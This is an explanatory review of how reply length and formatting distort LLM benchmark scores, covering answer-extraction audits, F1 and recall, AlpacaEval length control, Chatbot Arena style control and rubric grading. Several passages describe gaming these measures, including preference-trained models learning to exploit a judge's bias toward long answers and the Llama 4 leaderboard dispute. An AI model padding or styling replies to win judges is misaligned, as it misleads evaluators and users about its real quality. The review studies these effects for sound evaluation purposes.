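*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of marking replies to GSM8K. The first searched for "The final answer is" with digits straight after it. The second used a small language model, Claude 3 Haiku, to read each reply and extract the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 43.7% with the text search and 75.5% with Claude 3 Haiku. Gemini 1.5 Flash went from 25.8% to 69.3%, but Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, only went from 82.5% to 86.0%.

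The change also altered the models' ranking. Llama 3 8B scored higher than both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash when the pattern extracted the answers, but lower than both when a model extracted them.

These models are long out of date, and the extraction pattern was unusually strict. One GSM8K problem asks how much Eliza earns in a week with overtime. A reply ending "The final answer is $460" would fail because of the dollar sign before the digits, regardless of the reply's length.

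A larger audit shows how much the problem varies. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, ran 36 open models on 15 benchmarks and told each model to end its reply with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. The table gives the percentage of replies from six of the models that were parsing failures, meaning the software couldn't find an answer at all. CoQA asks questions about a passage of text, and MATH is a large set of competition problems.

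| Model | MMLU | CoQA | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 1B | 9.0 | 31.2 | 28.1 | 84.9 | 100 |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.6 | 6.4 | 1.2 | 18.5 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.9 | 0.0 | 25.4 | 92.1 | 100 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 33.3 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 50.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 16.7 |

Larger models usually fail less often, but the largest Llama model did far worse on MATH than the 8-billion-parameter one. Its results on MMLU and CoQA show that it could follow the instruction. The most likely explanation is that it had learned a different way to end mathematical answers and kept using it.

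A parsing failure lowers a model's score only if the answer was right. To find out how many unparsed answers were right, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used a large model to compare every reply with the correct answer. People who checked 3,212 of its verdicts agreed with 97.5% of them. On AIME, the parser could not read any answers from either the smallest or the largest Llama. The smallest lost about 3 percentage points as a result, or one problem out of 30, and the largest lost 33. On MATH, the largest lost 73 points, nearly all because of parsing failures.

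Reply length may explain some of the AIME failures. The researchers cut off every reply at 2,048 tokens, and a model still working at that point never writes "Final answer:". AIME problems need long solutions, and even models that almost never failed on GSM8K failed often on AIME. Ministral-3 14B lost 50 points on AIME, which means the judge found the right answer in 15 replies that the software couldn't read. Some of these replies may have stated the answer and run out of tokens while checking it, and others may have finished in the wrong format, but the failure rates don't distinguish between the two.

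### Rankings that change with the marking

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a European language model, includes a smaller audit in which people marked the answers. It covers three models and 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. The models were prompted to use the phrase "the answer is X". Each cell below shows the percentage marked correct using the pattern, then the percentage marked correct by a person.

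| Benchmark | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 80 / 80 | 79 / 85 | 84 / 89 |
| MMLU-Pro | 59 / 59 | 59 / 73 | 56 / 66 |
| GSM8K | 82 / 93 | 59 / 90 | 57 / 92 |
| GPQA Diamond | 46 / 46 | 54 / 62 | 42 / 50 |

On MMLU, Gemma scores one point above Qwen when the pattern extracts the answers and five points below when a person marks the replies. With 100 questions, neither gap is much evidence of which model is better in general. But the change of order comes entirely from the marking, because both methods were applied to the same replies. Marking by hand has a larger effect on the other benchmarks, turning a tie on MMLU-Pro into a 14-point lead for Qwen and cutting Gemma's lead on GSM8K from 23 points to three.

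*EuroLLM-22B* attributes the differences to formatting, such as bold, italic or boxed answers, and says that Gemma follows the format more strictly. A low token limit like the one in the larger audit can't explain the differences, because every model could write up to its maximum length.

### Exact match, F1 and recall

Once the software has found an answer to a multiple-choice question, it only has to compare letters. For questions with a short text answer, the common measures treat extra words very differently.

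Exact match gives one mark if the two texts are identical, usually after the software has removed capitals and punctuation, and otherwise none. The other measures count words in common. If the reply has a words, the reference answer has r words and they share c words, then

precision = c / a, recall = c / r, and F1 = 2c / (a + r).

Precision is the share of the reply that matches the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that appears in the reply. F1 combines the two.

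One CoQA question in the audit by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues asks what the ISA is. The reference answer is "Identity Structure Analysis (ISA)". Llama-3 1B replied with a 45-word sentence that gives the full name, then says who developed the method and what it is for. The software found no answer in it because the model had left out "Final answer:". Suppose it had gone on to compare the whole sentence with the reference:

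| Reply | Exact match | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Identity Structure Analysis (ISA)" | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "ISA" | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| The 45-word sentence | 0 | 1.00 | 0.16 |

The sentence gets full recall but a lower F1 score than the bare abbreviation. Adding words can never lower recall, so recall doesn't penalize longer answers. It also gives credit to a reply that names several candidates, as does the rule that accepts an answer anywhere in the text. But the experiment by Zhang, Das and Zhang showed that this extra credit doesn't always make wordy replies score higher than short ones.

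F1 falls steadily as words are added. If a reply contains the whole reference, then c = r and

F1 = 2r / (a + r),

which drops below 0.5 as soon as the reply is more than three times as long as the reference. For a one-word answer, a correct reply of four words is already too long.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues scored the passage questions with ROUGE-L, a metric related to F1 that also considers word order, and used 0.5 as the default threshold for a correct answer. The Gemma-3 models almost always wrote "Final answer:" on these questions, so the software could find their answers, but the three larger models still lost 28 to 31 points. On CoQA alone, Gemma-3 4B lost 43 points, all at the matching stage. The researchers attributed much of the loss to answers that followed the format but were too wordy to match.

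This is the clearest case in these audits of software marking models down for length. An overly generous model judge is unlikely to explain so large a gap, since people agreed with about 97% of its verdicts on these benchmarks. The prompt asked for the exact words from the passage, so answering in a full sentence also broke the instructions, but someone who asked what the ISA is would hardly call that sentence wrong.

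Fixing only the cases where the software finds no answer does little to reduce the errors. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small classifier to mark replies and tried using it only in those cases. On the passage questions, this raised the share of correct verdicts from 73.0% to 75.2%, compared with 89.2% when the classifier marked every reply. The researchers built the classifier themselves, but the comparison still shows that most of the errors were in replies where the software had found an answer.

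### Replies left out of the score

A tester can also exclude unreadable replies. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro to see whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy, and excluded outputs that broke the expected format.

Leaving out replies that the extractor can't read can raise a score considerably. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 80 of them in the required format, and 60 of those 80 answers are correct. Of the other 20, 5 are correct. A person reading every reply would give the model 65%. Counting the 20 unreadable replies as wrong gives 60%, and leaving them out gives 75%.

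Dropping the unreadable replies raises the score in this example because they are less accurate than the rest. Tao and colleagues report something similar for small models, which often failed to follow instructions and were often wrong when they failed. If the unreadable replies were more accurate than the rest, as they might be for a strong model that formats its answers unusually, dropping them would lower the score. Either way, the score does not directly penalize a model for breaking the format by writing too much.

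### Format and length

Most of the gap between software and human marking seems to come from format rather than wordiness. Qwen-3 32B lost 31 points on GSM8K in the *EuroLLM-22B* audit but less than one point in the audit by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues. Gemma-3 27B lost 11 points in the first and less than one in the second. The same models are unlikely to have been so much wordier in one audit than in the other on the same benchmark, but the audits used different phrases and patterns, which could easily have this effect.

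The "Final answer:" pattern worked well for GSM8K but badly elsewhere. On MMLU, Qwen lost 28 points with it and only 6 with "the answer is X". The software extracted almost all of Qwen's MMLU answers with "Final answer:", so the loss came from matching them to the correct answers. Perhaps Qwen wrote more than the letter, such as the text of the option.

A comparison within the larger audit supports the same conclusion. Gemma-3 27B lost 0.8 points on GSM8K and 29.0 on MATH, again mostly at the matching stage. Models explain their working on both benchmarks, but GSM8K answers are plain numbers, while MATH answers often contain fractions, roots and other symbols that a model can write in several ways. Most of the mid-sized and larger models also lost similar amounts at the matching stage on MATH, about 20 to 27 points. That looks more like a fault in how the software handled mathematical notation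 than a difference in style between models.

In one example from MATH, Falcon-3 7B solved a geometry problem in several headed steps and wrote the correct answer, 45, after "Final answer:" as instructed. The software found the answer but rejected it because the model had put it in a box, a common way to mark a final result in mathematical typesetting. A one-line reply with the same box would also have failed, and the long solution should have passed without the box.

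Errors in automatic answer extraction mostly lower scores. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues report totals for 13 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on three types of task. Software marking gave a lower score than the model judge in 37 of the 39 combinations of model and task type, and in the other two it was higher by at most 0.3 points. Larger upward errors occur on single benchmarks, such as 5.8 points for Apertus 8B on GPQA. Hedged replies could cause such errors, but so could replies that argue for one option and then name the correct letter of another.

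Extraction can raise or lower the scores of longer replies, depending on the rule. Recall and rules that accept the answer anywhere favour longer replies, while exact match, F1 and "take the last number" work against them. Length doesn't affect a search for a fixed phrase as long as the phrase is there and the reply isn't cut off. In the audits that measured the effect, wordy replies lost marks more often than they gained them, so for this kind of marking the effect is mostly the opposite of the grading claim. A benchmark that marks by recall could still fit the claim, but none of these audits measured how much credit such a benchmark gives to replies that list several answers.

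### Making answers easier to extract

Telling models to write only the answer makes extraction easier, but it also changes the answers. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared three instructions: write only "Final answer:" and the answer, finish with that phrase after any amount of reasoning, or reply in any form. A model judge can mark all three kinds of reply, so the comparison doesn't depend on extraction. Averaged over all the models, GSM8K accuracy was 43.1% with the first instruction and 73.6% with each of the others. On MMLU, the three scores were within three points of each other. This fits the earlier finding that reasoning text helps mostly with mathematics.

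On the CoQA passage questions, accuracy was 71.3% with the answer alone, 76.5% with the phrase at the end and 86.7% with no required format. These questions need little calculation, so extra reasoning probably doesn't explain the jump to 86.7%. Models may have trouble copying an exact span of text on request. The judge may also have accepted some longer replies because they contained the right answer somewhere, which would be an example of the grading claim under a different kind of marking.

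A strict format can also lead a model to answer before it reasons. Tam and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode, which forces the output into labelled fields that software can read directly. On the last-letters task, which Wei and colleagues also used, the model filled in the answer field before the reasoning field every time. It scored 1.8%, compared with 56.7% in plain text, because the reasoning again came too late to help.

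The result was very different for a task with a fixed list of answers. When Gemini 1.5 Flash had to choose a diagnosis from 49 diseases, JSON mode raised its score from 41.6% to 84.9%. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode restricts the model to the permitted answers, while plain-text responses tend to include distractions that make the answer harder to extract.

Using a model to mark the replies avoids most of these problems, because it can recognise 45 in a box or a name inside a sentence. Long replies can still cause errors. In the larger audit, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues traced 22% of the 80 disagreements between people and the judge to long replies with several valid steps or partial answers that interfered with its marking. That is about 18 of 3,212 replies. But the judge was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the reply agreed with it.

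## Pairwise comparisons by model judges and human voters

Automatic extraction works when there is one correct answer to compare a reply with. A request for travel advice or a cover letter has many acceptable answers, so testers show a judge two replies and ask which is better. The judge must also decide how much detail is enough, so length can affect the verdict in more ways than it can under a fixed rule.

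### Asking for more detail on AlpacaEval

In the version of AlpacaEval that Dubois and colleagues studied in 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, was both the fixed baseline and the judge. AlpacaEval's developers randomised the order of the two replies but did not correct for length, because people in their data also tended to prefer longer replies. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, the judge's preference for longer replies was easy to exploit, in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

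Dubois and colleagues tested this by running the same models with an ordinary prompt, with an instruction to be as concise as possible while including all necessary information, and with an instruction to give as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates (%) before and after length control.

| Model | Concise | Concise, controlled | Ordinary | Ordinary, controlled | Detailed | Detailed, controlled |
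| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% with the ordinary prompt because its answers are compared with its own. One sentence in the prompt could lower that score to 22.9% or raise it to 64.3%. Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4 were almost level with ordinary prompts, but if just one developer had asked its model for detail, that model would have led the other by more than 7 points.

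These models are about three years old, so the figures may not hold for current ones. They also don't establish whether judges prefer the longer of two equally good replies. A model told to be concise may leave out something the reader wanted, and then the judge is right to prefer the fuller reply.

### The length-control regression

To estimate the win rate at equal length, Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. It adds up several terms and converts the total into a probability:

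P(model wins) = σ(quality + length + instruction), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

- The quality term is θₘ − θ_b, the difference in general strength between the model m and the baseline b.
- The length term is φ × tanh(d / s). Here d is the model's length minus the baseline's on that instruction, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict.
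- The instruction term is (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ, where γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline. It allows for a model that does relatively well or badly on harder instructions.

The tanh function rises steeply near zero and levels off just below 1, so the first extra paragraph increases its value much more than the tenth does.

Suppose a model is somewhat weaker than the baseline, with a quality term of −0.4. Its length coefficient φ is 1, its reply is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the instruction term is zero. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the total is −0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36, and the predicted win rate is about 59%. At equal length the total would be −0.4 and the win rate about 40%, so the weaker model is predicted to win more often than not only because its reply is longer. If the reply were two standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the predicted win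 rate would rise only to about 64%.

To get the controlled score, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero for every instruction and average the resulting probabilities. A model compared with itself still gets 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline still turns a score of 40% into 60%.

A developer could try to game this adjustment by truncating replies that were likely to lose anyway. Losses would then coincide with short replies, the regression would attribute them to length, and the controlled score would rise. Dubois and colleagues guard against this with a small penalty on large values of the length coefficient φ, so that the regression attributes losses to quality first.

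Length control reduced the typical variation across the three prompts from 25% to 10%. It also moved the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose replies were just over half as long as the baseline's, up 20 places on the leaderboard. Open models that developers had trained on preference ratings lost the most places, as one would expect if they had learned to exploit the judge's bias toward longer answers.

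### When length carries information

The main objection to length control is that longer replies are often better because of what they contain. The controlled score estimates how a model would do if its answers changed length without losing any content, but a model that halves its reply has to leave something out.

This could happen in practice because of how the regression estimates φ. The estimate depends on whether a model wins more often on instructions where its reply is longer than the baseline's. A model that knows a lot about gardening and little about tax might write long, helpful replies about gardening and short, poor ones about tax. Its wins would then coincide with its long replies, and the adjustment would treat part of the benefit of its gardening knowledge as a length effect.

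The prompt experiment shows how hard it is to separate the effect of length from the effect of content. GPT-4 Turbo's concise replies scored 41.9% after length control. They would have scored 50% if they differed from its ordinary replies only in length and the adjustment were exact. The 8-point shortfall could come from lost content or from a preference for length that the adjustment failed to remove.

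Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, investigated what the judge was responding to by splitting its assessment of a reply's quality into two parts. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and politeness, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the reply, which they measure by its conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is to someone who has read the question. Repeating a sentence adds words but almost no entropy.

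Hu and colleagues then changed either desirability or information mass while holding the other as steady as they could, again with GPT-4 Turbo as baseline and judge. In one test they pasted the same reply three times, which tripled the length without adding information, and the win rate fell below 50%. Replies full of broad, unrelated details also did much worse than ordinary replies with a similar information mass. When they asked for more or less detail without otherwise affecting desirability, detailed replies beat ordinary ones and ordinary ones beat concise ones.

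So the crudest form of the grading claim, that judges simply reward longer text, is wrong about this judge. But a reply pasted three times has an obvious fault, while the commentary that people complain about is usually relevant, fluent and new, such as a paragraph of background that the reader didn't ask for. Such text adds information mass, and entropy doesn't measure whether anyone needs the information.

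Hu and colleagues also wrote a prompt that asks for a "richly detailed" response, with every part relevant and logical. The prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70.2%, and GPT-3.5's from 15.5% to 29.9%. The models hadn't changed, and the judge's verdicts are the only evidence that the new replies were better.

In one example, the instruction is to decide whether a tweet calling a woman an idiot is offensive. One reply is more than 575 words long, and the AlpacaEval reference answer is much shorter. The model judge chose the long reply, but people chose the short one.

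As an alternative to length control, Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca, a benchmark that keeps reference answers of several lengths and compares each reply with one of similar length. The model judge and the people agreed on the tweet once the reference answer was about as long as the reply. Because the judge reads two real texts, this method avoids the imaginary replies used in the regression. Hu and colleagues also used AdapAlpaca to re-examine models trained by direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model towards the preferred answer in each of many pairs. The trained models still improved when lengths matched, but by less than on AlpacaEval, so greater length accounted for part of their original gain.

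Matching doesn't penalize unnecessary length, which is a drawback when measuring usefulness. If a model writes 600 words where 50 would do, its opponent also gets 600 words. Like length control, matching can remove an advantage that came from length, but neither method rewards a model for stopping at the right point.

### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

On Chatbot Arena, the judges are the site's visitors. It began as a doctoral research project at Berkeley, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of their matches. Each model has a strength β, and

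P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B).

The site chooses the model strengths that best fit all the votes at once, so a win against a strong opponent counts for more than a win against a weak one. It then rescales these strengths so that a model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win 64% of the votes between them.

In August 2024 the site's organisers introduced style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. It adds four features to the regression: the length of each reply in tokens and the number of headers, lists and bold passages. Each feature enters as a proportional difference,

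(f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B),

which the organisers then standardise. A reply of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives about 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times.

The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. In an otherwise even match, a reply one standard deviation longer than its rival would therefore win about 56% of the votes, an advantage worth roughly 43 rating points. That is a modest push on any single vote, but many models on the leaderboard were closer together than that, and several moved a long way:

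| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Controlling for formatting alone moved some models further than controlling for length alone, even though formatting has smaller coefficients. Long replies tend to contain more lists and headers, so when the regression leaves length out, the coefficient for lists includes part of length's effect and rises from 0.031 to 0.111. The votes therefore don't show precisely how much of the effect comes from length and how much from formatting.

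LMSYS also acknowledged the objection that style control could remove some deserved credit, since a reply that explains its reasoning is longer and may be better as a result. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials, which would show the effect of length when the content stays the same.

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025. Other voting sites have adopted the idea. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time, since voters may mark down a model that keeps them waiting.

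### The Llama 4 dispute

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is an example of how much style could raise a model's ranking. Meta released it in April 2025, shortly before style control became the default, and a version of it took second place on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon noticed the public model lacked the leaderboard version's expressive, emoji-filled style.

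On 8 April, LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced by the software developer Willison, 2025). LMArena changed its policies and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the customised version consistently gave longer and more engaging replies than the public one. The public version ranked 32nd when The Decoder (2025) checked a few days later.

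Meta partly disclosed the difference in its launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, by attributing the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, though the leaderboard carried no notice that the result didn't apply to the model visitors could download.

The fall from 2nd to 32nd is a poor measure of the effect of length. The two versions also differed in tone, use of emoji and perhaps other ways, and The Decoder notes that score differences between models were often marginal, so a small change in score could lower a model's rank by many places. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and emotional tone to the regression, and the experimental Maverick dropped in rank. Length had a coefficient of 0.2381, almost the same as in 2024, while the largest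 coefficient for any category of tone was −0.0428 and the one for emoji was close to zero. Tone and emoji may have made the model recognisable without winning it many votes.

### Newer votes

Length has continued to affect votes. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found fairly stable style coefficients in votes from April to July 2025, and two studies from autumn 2026 found that length still had an effect, though they differed on its size.

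In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Chatbot Arena. They included only votes in which the voter chose a winner, and only the text visible at the time of the vote, not hidden reasoning. After accounting for which model wrote each reply, and for formatting, readability and vocabulary, they found that a reply one standard deviation longer than its rival had 8.3% higher odds of winning. In an even match, that would raise its chance from 50% to about 52%.

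Length mattered far more among short replies than among long ones. Zilinskas and colleagues found that the same relative difference in length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning in the shorter half of the data, but only 6.3% higher odds in the longer half. If two replies were otherwise evenly matched, the longer one would win about 59% of the votes in the shorter half and 51.5% in the longer half. The typical reply was 691 tokens long. Length probably mattered more among short replies because they often lack something the voter wanted, while long ones seldom do, but the votes don't record voters' reasons.

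Two other features had a larger effect than length. Replies with more bold text had 11.0% higher odds of winning, and those with a more varied vocabulary had 16.8% higher odds. Zilinskas and colleagues measured vocabulary within a moving window of 50 tokens, so this isn't another effect of length. In conversations of several turns, the effect of bold text fell from 15.8% to 3.1%. The effect of length fell from 10.9% to 7.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

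Huang and colleagues found a stronger pattern in a smaller set of votes. They had ten AI agents each train the same base model into a chat assistant, then asked people, some of them at a conference on language models, to compare the assistants' replies blind. The longer reply won 72% of the 999 votes that picked a winner between replies of different lengths. Its win rate rose from 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other reply to 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

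Much of that 72% may reflect quality rather than length. A model that stops after one sentence may be badly trained, and 21% of the lowest-rated assistant's replies were under 150 characters. When Huang and colleagues fitted the style-control regression, the coefficient for length was 0.169, with a margin of error that included zero. The coefficients for lists (0.294) and bold text (0.223) were larger.

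A follow-up gives some support to the view that short replies lost because they lacked content. The agents received the votes on their own models and had three more days to train them. The agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had produced the lowest-rated assistant, with a median reply of 61 tokens. Its new version had a median of 508 tokens, and its deficit against a reference model from NVIDIA shrank from 207 points to 35. The regression behind these ratings already adjusts for length, so by that measure the gain came from something else, such as more complete answers.

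But the extra training may have improved more than completeness. Another assistant gained 98 points while its replies stayed about the same length. The median reply from the assistant trained by GPT-6 Astra fell from 519 tokens to 305, yet it did no worse against the reference model. The adjustment may also have been too weak for such extreme differences in length. In the second round of voting, the length coefficient was 0.394, more than twice the earlier figure.

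Voters in this experiment did not see the assistants' hidden reasoning. The assistant trained by Muse Spark 1.3 reasoned at great length and had the best score on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, but it came eighth out of ten with voters. Its long reasoning improved its accuracy in mathematics, but in 8.6% of its replies it used up its token limit while still reasoning, and the site had to ask it for a final answer, which left some people with a rushed reply.

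### Differences by task

A single coefficient can also hide differences between tasks. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes differently when models answered by searching the web. It stopped applying style control by default to its search leaderboard while it studied the difference, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. A reply built from search results contains citations and quoted findings, so voters may judge its length differently from that of an ordinary chat reply.

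Zilinskas and colleagues broke down the effects of formatting, but not of length, by type of task. Code blocks raised the odds of winning by 13.1% on coding requests and lowered them by 6.1% on writing. Bold text helped with explanations, summaries and advice, but did not clearly help with translation. These figures are rough because the tasks were sorted with simple keyword rules that left about a third of the prompts unclassified. Still, the figures suggest that voters reward formatting partly according to whether it suits the task, which a bias unrelated to content would not easily explain.

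### Checking adjusted rankings against other tests

If length and formatting mislead voters, correcting for them should make a ranking agree more closely with independent tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this for Compar:IA. On the live leaderboard in July 2026, the correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

They compared the original and adjusted rankings with seven benchmarks that don't rely on votes. The broadest, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, covered 38 of the models. Its rank correlation was 0.717 with the original ranking, 0.703 with the ranking adjusted for formatting, and 0.635 with the ranking adjusted for formatting, length and language. Adjusting for formatting alone lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, though never by enough to rule out chance. The index didn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so it can't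 be used to check the two most striking changes in rank.

This is evidence against the idea that style control reveals a model's true ability, but it doesn't show that the original ranking is the better guide for users. A capable model can still write more than people need, and these benchmarks would not measure that.

Dubois and colleagues found that length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Chatbot Arena's voters also favoured longer replies. If that increase is real, AlpacaEval's judge probably favoured length more strongly than the voters did.

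Evidence on newer judges is less direct. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that preference models, which predict which reply people would choose, favour longer replies even when the quality is equal or lower. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the two chat benchmarks with model judges, WildBench and Arena-Hard, had rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.85 with the human ranking without style control. Such close agreement is reassuring if the aim is to predict votes, but it would also occur if judges and voters both favoured longer replies. Ten assistants are too few to tell how much of the agreement comes from that shared preference.

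According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, in July 2026 it began ranking models with reward models, which are automatic judges that score replies based on millions of its users' preferences. Unless Arena corrects for style there too, these judges will probably learn the voters' preference for length. In the same month, Arena added a ranking that takes into account factual accuracy, which voters often can't check.

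## Grading against a rubric

With a rubric, somebody decides in advance how much detail is enough, and the judge only checks the reply against a list of criteria. A judge's preference for long answers therefore has less room to affect the score than in a pairwise comparison. But longer replies can score higher even when the judge marks every criterion correctly, because each extra sentence is another chance to meet one.

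### Ten criteria and two answers

Suppose someone has just burned a finger on a pan and asks a chatbot what to do. An invented rubric gives one point for each of ten pieces of advice:

| Criterion | Focused answer | Exhaustive answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold the burn under cool running water | yes | yes |
| Keep it there for 20 minutes | yes | yes |
| Take off any rings | yes | yes |
| Don't use ice or butter | yes | yes |
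| Cover the burn loosely | yes | yes |
| When to see a doctor | yes | yes |
| Leave blisters alone | no | yes |
| Which painkillers to take | no | yes |
| Signs of infection | no | yes |
| Check tetanus vaccination | no | no |
| Score | 6 | 9 |

The focused answer takes about 50 words and the exhaustive one about 400. The person at the sink needs the first few points immediately and can read about infection tomorrow, so the focused answer may well be more useful. The judge has made no mistakes and has no preference for length, but the rubric has no criterion for how quickly a reader finds the advice about water.

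If the exhaustive answer also had 200 words on the history of burn treatment, it would still score 9. Unless a criterion deducts points, extra text can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. Suppose u criteria are still unmet and each further sentence has a chance q of meeting any given one of them. Then n further sentences add on average

u × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

points. The focused answer has four unmet criteria. If q is 3%, 20 more sentences add about 1.8 points and 40 add about 2.8. The gain per sentence shrinks but never becomes negative, so a model that can't see the rubric does best by mentioning everything that might be on it.

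This coverage effect differs from the grading claim, which is about replies of the same quality. Here, the exhaustive answer is better by the rubric's standard. Whether it is better for the reader depends on whether the rubric lists only what the reader needs or everything an expert would like to see.

### Coverage in a medical benchmark

Zhao, Yang and colleagues tested whether longer answers scored higher on their own benchmark in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026). Physicians wrote a rubric in Chinese for each clinical case, and a model judge marked each criterion separately. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 of the cases. From concise to detailed, DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 500 characters to 1,900, and Qwen's from about 820 to 2,520. On a scale from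 0 to 1, scores rose by an average of 0.058 per additional 1,000 characters. At that rate, switching from concise to detailed answers would raise DeepSeek's score by about 0.08 and Qwen's by about 0.10.

The instructions changed both the content and the length of the models' answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of coverage from a judge's preference for length. Coverage is the more likely explanation, because the judge agreed with the majority of three physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. But that check used replies from only one model, and the agreement may not hold for heavily padded text.

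A correct but brief answer loses points on one group of criteria. The prompts asked for an interpretation of a laboratory report, but the rubrics also gave points for stating the relevant medical rule and naming a source for it. The ten models in the main test earned an average of 16.5% of those points. Zhao and colleagues defend the criteria because a named source lets a clinician check the recommendation. But a model that habitually cites guidelines will score higher than one that reaches the same conclusion without citing them.

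The researchers also estimated what all ten models would score at a common reference length. The ranking on cases built from real laboratory records didn't change. On shorter cases with an explicit question, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 0.453 to 0.407 and lost second place to Kimi-K3, which rose from 0.442 to 0.456. Baichuan-M4 stayed first with 0.658. Length could therefore change the order of two models with close scores, but it didn't account for the larger gaps.

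Adjusting for length can also make almost no difference. In *NoeVera* (2026), Guha Neogi, Mastorakis and colleagues used rubrics to grade AI systems that answer research questions about running language models efficiently. Adjusting the scores to a common length of 1,240 words changed them by less than 0.01 and left the rankings the same. Either length had little effect on the judges' scores or the systems' answers were similar in length.

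### HealthBench and its length adjustment

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. GPT-4.1 decides whether a reply meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). Some criteria describe things to avoid, such as technical jargon, and length and level of detail count as part of communication quality. A wordy reply can therefore lose points, but only if it breaks a criterion that a physician wrote for that conversation.

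A later benchmark, HealthBench Professional, concentrates on realistic clinical work. LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional*, a page that tracks published results, treats the length-adjusted score as the standard one. The reported adjustment is 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters above 2,000. For a reply of L characters,

adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (L − 2,000) / 500.

At that rate, a reply of 4,000 characters loses 1.47 × 4, or about 5.9 points. The formula fits the figures for GPT-5.6 Terra, which had a raw score of 62.4 and an average reply of 3,618 characters. It gives an adjusted score of 57.6, and the tracking site BenchLM lists 57.7. This is weak confirmation because it covers only one model, but a very different rate would not have produced that match.

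The length adjustment on the original HealthBench raises the scores of short answers. LLM Reference's *HealthBench* lists a GPT-5.6 model whose replies average 1,764 characters, with a raw score of 55.6 and an adjusted score of 57.0. The formula for HealthBench Professional would have added only about 0.7 points instead of 1.4, so the original benchmark must use a different rate or reference length.

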